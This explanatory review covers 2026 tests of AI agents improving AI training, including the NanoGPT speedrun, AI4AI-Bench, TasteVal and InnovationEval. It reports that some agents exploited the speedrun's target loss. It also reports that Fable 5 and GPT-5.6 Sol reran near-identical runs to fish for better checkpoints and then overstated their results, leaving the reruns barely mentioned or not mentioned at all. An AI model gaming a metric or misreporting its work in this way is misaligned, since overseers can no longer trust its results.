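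For example, suppose an agent speeds up training by 0.8% for $500, by 1.1% for $1,500 and by 1.3% for $3,250. People need $2,500 per 1%, so they would gain 0.2%, 0.6% and 1.3% for the same amounts. The horizon is $3,250, where the two gains are equal. But spending that much on the agent would be a mistake, because it saves nothing over human work. Stopping at $500 would save $1,500, since people would need $2,000 to gain the same 0.8%. METR suggests the largest such saving as a second measure, but finds the horizon easier to estimate.

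METR tested six models on the speedrun, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%.

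The agents mostly tuned hyperparameters. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which combined a few settings in different ways. The contest's maintainer called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models, although he praised a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, and those accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the others only exploited the contest's target loss, for instance by freezing part of the network just before the loss reached the target.

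The comparison counts processors in the agents' costs but only pay in the human figure, which disadvantages the agents less than it seems to. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks its own setup wasted many of them. But even if Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5% improvement at no cost, people could have matched it for $3,750, so its horizon could not have been much above $3,300. Cutting costs would therefore not be enough to give an agent a much longer horizon, and it would have to find more improvements.

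The assumed price of human progress matters a lot more:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest price, even the two models change order. METR calls its estimate of $2,500 highly uncertain. The estimate leaves out the work behind the research papers contributors drew on, and METR's figures suggest that an original idea takes about eight times as much effort per 1% as a borrowed one. The results are therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding how much to spend on an agent.

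METR lists other limits. The measure works only on problems with a single score and fairly steady progress, which excludes much of AI research. The starting record already contained improvements by AI, which left less for the agents to find. The companies have not said whether they trained their models on this contest. The horizon is undefined once an agent beats people at every budget. The test covered only agents working alone, while researchers usually work with them. METR expects a researcher who uses an agent sensibly to do better than either alone, but some earlier experiments found that people did worse with AI help than without it.

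METR compares its horizons with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the contest since 2024 and concludes that agents alone have had little effect on progress in the contest. This conclusion applies to the models METR tested. According to an article about the measure on the news site The Decoder, these did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which had already been released.

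## Whether agents that tune well can also do research

In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents gained mostly by adjusting hyperparameters, and these gains were small compared with what people had achieved. Tuning may be a lesser skill that an agent can master without being able to invent a method. Or research may consist largely of patient tuning, in which case agents that get better at tuning are also getting better at research. Several groups ran tests in 2026 that help decide between these two possibilities.

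### Changing a number or changing the algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a hyperparameter as a number that the training algorithm takes as given, so doubling the learning rate is tuning. An algorithmic change rewrites the algorithm itself, for example by adding a new term to the loss it minimises or replacing the rule that updates the weights. One line of code can replace a learning rule and a thousand lines can leave it unchanged, so the size of the edit doesn't matter.

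They gave agents ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm, and told them to improve it. An agent had four hours on one NVIDIA B300 processor, during which it could test ideas with a cheap stand-in for the real metric. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluation that the agent could not run. A result better than the original algorithm's gets the score

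$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{q - q_0}{q^* - q_0}$$

where $q$ is the quality the agent reached, $q_0$ is the quality of the original and $q^*$ is the best possible value. Matching the original therefore scores 0.1. In one project, which removes 70% of a language model's weights, the original method left a perplexity of 53.4 and one agent brought it down to 16.2. The score uses the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from 3.98 to 2.79. A perfect model would reach 0, so the agent covered 30% of the distance and scored 0.37.

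Chi and colleagues tested 29 combinations of model, agent software and reasoning effort on all ten projects. The average score was 0.166, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original algorithm. The low averages are less bad than they sound, because a perfect score often requires something no method could achieve, such as predicting every word of a text with certainty. No people took the test for comparison.

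The agents' edits are more informative. A language model sorted the edits in 263 submissions. In 141, the agent changed only how the run went: its length, its hyperparameters, which saved copy of the model to keep, or how many weights to train. In the other 122, the agent changed how the model learned, through its loss, update rule, training data or the signal it learned from. Those 122 submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141.

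Chi and colleagues point out that the comparison was not randomised, since stronger models made algorithmic changes more often. Much of the gap also comes from one project, in which a language model learns to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The original algorithm, reinforcement learning, solved 17% of the test puzzles. Some agents instead generated large numbers of puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. Five attempts solved every test puzzle. Without this project, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

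Even the most successful algorithmic change in the test, the use of imitation learning, was a good choice of a known method for the problem, not a new algorithm.

Raising reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, from its lowest to its highest level increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learned from 8% to 64%. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues think that effort mostly makes agents willing to attempt an algorithmic change. But with more effort, the GPT-5.6 agents also ran more tests within their four hours, a median of 16 instead of 4, and agents were less likely to submit code that produced no usable model. These two changes probably explain some of the higher score.

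The distinction between tuning a hyperparameter and changing an algorithm is not always clear. Chi and colleagues count reweighting a term in the loss as an algorithmic change, although the weight is just a number. A hyperparameter search can also produce what amounts to a different algorithm, as when a large enough value of Adam's epsilon constant turns it into the momentum method.

### Where the speedrun's gains came from

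The NanoGPT speedrun provides a long public record of what people do to improve training. Contributors train a language model with 124 million weights on eight H100 processors until its validation loss reaches 3.28, and the fastest code holds the record. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a speedup of 31 times. METR went through the code behind each record, with help from Claude Code, and graded the depth of the idea:

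| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | adopting a library, changing a setting | halving a cap on the model's output scores |
| Moderate | adapting a technique in a way that needs expertise | raising the batch size in three stages |
| Deep | a new idea, or an unexpected use of one from elsewhere | adding stored numbers for each pair of neighbouring tokens |
| Breakthrough | new research that others adopt widely | the Muon optimiser |

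Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, and deep ideas and breakthroughs supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5. Because speedups multiply, each group's share of the progress is better measured in halvings of training time. Training time halved about five times over the whole period, and shallow and moderate ideas were responsible for roughly 4.4 of those halvings.

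That doesn't mean most of the improvement came from tuning. Moderate ideas need expertise by definition, and many shallow ones had nothing to do with hyperparameters. Record 12, for example, made training 30% faster by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for computing attention. The switch took little thought, but it depended on the work of building the tool.

METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Techniques that contributors imported from papers or libraries gave a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted substantially gave 3.0, and ideas they invented for the speedrun gave 1.6. (The product is about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding.) Most of the speedrun's progress came from research that people had done elsewhere. But the factor for inventions is probably too low, since it doesn't include the records that came from refining Muon later.

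Inventions also became more common. Muon was the only one among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Early contributors could catch up with published research, and there was presumably less left to import later.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. METR graded none of them as deep, but it notes that they look much like other recent records and that four are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts preceded these records or how much the people directed the work. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

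### Ten thousand runs with internet access

A separate track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of time. Contributors may change only the optimiser, the schedule, the starting weights and the hyperparameters, so it is close to a pure tuning contest. In this track, Muon with Hyperball only tied with a well-tuned ordinary Muon.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that the company let work on this track for two weeks in the spring. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5. They could read other contributors' proposals online, and they used about 14,000 processor-hours for about 10,000 training runs. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

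Both agents were good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining published methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. Their later progress relied on methods that people posted during the contest. Claude had stopped working, and it found one of these methods, Contra-Muon, only because the restart made it download the latest proposals.

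The agents also made a mistake seen in published research. When they tried a new optimiser, they sometimes tuned the settings specific to it without first retuning the learning rate. They gave up on Shampoo and SOAP this way in the first round, perhaps too early, since both agents' final recipes used SOAP for part of the network. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, which can make a good schedule look bad. The agents also kept adding components but rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove components one at a time and retune some of the settings, the record improved by about 20 steps.

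People still intervened throughout, about 100 times in all, mostly to check progress, but also when an agent broke the rules, stuck to one method or stopped. Claude in particular kept saying it had run out of ideas and waiting for instructions, which took up about 22 hours in the first round alone.

### Fable 5's run without internet access

In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), Prime Intellect repeated the contest with newer models and no internet access, partly because it suspected that the earlier agents had concentrated too much on other people's proposals. It made 153 runs with 18 models, and each run used eight H200 processors. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with fixed seeds and beat the target loss by a margin that luck would produce only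 about once in a thousand claims.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

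The ranking is less clear than it looks because the runs lasted for different lengths of time, as the final column shows. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, which is more than Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that point. This variation is far too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

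None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice in this way. Stronger models repeated borderline trials with three seeds, and used eight only when the result looked promising. After each improvement they tested every component again and removed those that had stopped helping. They also retried ideas that had failed under an older recipe. Once Fable 5 could find no more gains from single changes, it began to test pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helped together. One late retest was worth 31 steps.

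Much of this depends on understanding noise. The instructions slightly overestimated the seed noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it instead of relying on the estimate. In 42 runs, possibly including some of those 62, the agent found that even repeating a run with the same seed changes the loss a little, because graphics processors do not compute identically every time. This variation is much smaller than the difference between seeds. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences with the same amount of computing.

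Some agents also ran small calculations before training. Muon's steps are only approximately equal in every direction, and with the usual coefficients they vary from about 0.68 to 1.13. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients and found some that brought every step within 0.1% of 1. Training the model with these gave a slightly higher loss, so it dropped the idea, which would have been the right decision for a researcher too.

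Prime Intellect reports that the startup Intology had found much less progress in a similar test. Intology's agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s, also without internet access, and recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months. The two percentages measure different gaps, so they aren't directly comparable. But more time doesn't fully explain Fable 5's result, since it had closed 41% of its gap after one day.

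### Choosing experiments compared with human experts

Both speedrun tests measure the ability to choose experiments and the ability to program them together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by having the model under test only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning language models, and each run may use up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

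A model's compute multiplier compares how much compute an expert and the model need to reach the same score. If an expert reaches their final score in 40 GPU-hours and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never reaches that score, the multiplier depends instead on how early the expert passed the model's final score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with it cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

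Jaffe and Sherburn then had a language model with web access classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. A tuned submission follows a known recipe with different settings, a composed one combines known parts in a new way, a modified one changes the structure of a part, and an invented one contains a part that no earlier work describes. The language model classified none of the submissions as invented. In runs with a multiplier below 0.5, most submissions were tuned, while in better runs most were composed. After reaching a first working solution, older models such as o1 often used the rest of their budget on hyperparameter sweeps.

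The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts invented nothing either, at least within 40 GPU-hours. The lack of inventions in the agents' runs is therefore much less informative, because it doesn't distinguish the agents from experienced researchers on the same test.

People were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. Fable 5, by contrast, experimented carefully in the speedrun, possibly because Prime Intellect's rules discussed noise and required eight runs for every record, which made the problem hard to overlook.

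The tasks also suited the models because submissions could be scored quickly and reliably. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric and the validation data, so the models had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts Opus 5 was compared with had the metric. But a large drop is plausible, because without a metric a model has to decide what counts as better before it can tune anything.

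The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach the level of a good human solution is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it.

### Rediscovering a method that people invented

An agent can do well in all of these tests without inventing anything. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to develop a new post-training technique. The researchers compared the agents' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen. SDPO lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours and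 a strong existing method as a baseline, but no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But its method slowed training, and some of the gains were outside the scope of the task. At equal running time, the gains within scope came to 15% of SDPO's improvement. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

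Both models nevertheless overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. In the speedrun, the same model had repeated runs to find out whether an improvement was real, and the rule about eight fixed seeds made fishing for lucky results nearly useless.

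Later models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which should have made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent with a partial version of SDPO, though it did not give a source for the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Since these models already had the idea, their results suggest that part of the gap between the agents and the human researchers here is in getting a method to work, which includes tuning it.

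The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had already succeeded, and nobody knows how many capable researchers had looked for such a method and failed. One run per model, compared with one successful paper, is weak evidence of how often agents would succeed if they tried many different problems. But 3,000 GPU-hours and a clear metric were not enough for these two models on this problem.

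### Research without a single score

Two case studies removed the fixed target. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, presents them as "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public and the paper's authors judge the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the judges have spent months on the question. R&D World reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with an additional run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had six days, a $3,000 language model budget, credits for processors and full web access.

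The conclusion in the title rests on a small sample of two papers, and authors may prefer an approach that resembles their own. The argument for doing such studies is stronger than the evidence from them so far. Most tests of AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on those may not carry over to questions where it's unclear what an answer would look like.

METR's latest results support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming. When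 METR had models design new tests of AI systems, which is a large part of its own research, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Mathematics and code provide plenty of these. It may take months to judge whether a research direction was worth choosing, and the judgment may still be a matter of opinion, so there is much less to train on. Hyperparameter tuning is easier to train for because a program can check the results.

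### Tuning as a substitute for ideas, or as most of research

Several results support the view that tuning is a shallow substitute for ideas. The agents in Prime Intellect's spring experiment made no progress when they had to be original, and Fable 5 failed to find a new training method despite a large budget. Older and weaker models fall back on sweeping settings, and in *AI4AI-Bench* the submissions that only swept settings scored lower. Under this view, an agent can look productive while it still has settings to try and papers to use, but it stops making progress when those run out.

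There is also good evidence for the opposite view. Most of the speedrun's gains came from shallow and moderate ideas, and the experts in *TasteVal* also relied on known parts. Fable 5 closed four fifths of a gap that skilled people had opened, mainly by measuring noise, repeating trials and retesting old failures. A good researcher's week probably also includes a lot of that work and few inventions.

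Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "invented". METR counts the speedrun's stored numbers for token pairs as an invention, although they combine a technique from 2017 with a more recent one from DeepSeek. Under the stricter definition in *TasteVal*, the same idea might well count as composed. By that standard, people rarely invent anything in a few days either, and it would take many more runs to find out whether agents do so less often.

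The two views are easier to reconcile when we consider where the methods come from. Combining and tuning known methods can produce large gains, but most of the methods used in the speedrun came from research outside the contest. Fable 5 had no internet access, but it had learned from years of published work on optimisers, and its winning methods resembled existing ones. Such an agent can probably do much of the work of turning published ideas into a better recipe. The evidence that it can keep producing new ideas is much weaker, and the speedrun's later records suggest that new ideas matter more as a field uses up the published ones.

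These tests may already understate what agents can do, since most of them used models that their developers have since replaced. The lack of new training methods also doesn't reflect a general inability to discover things. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a comparison of public data from August, found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but that the discovery of optimisations, the category closest to the speedrun, had not accelerated dramatically. METR adds that AI companies may well be making discoveries that they don't disclose. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which reported that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.
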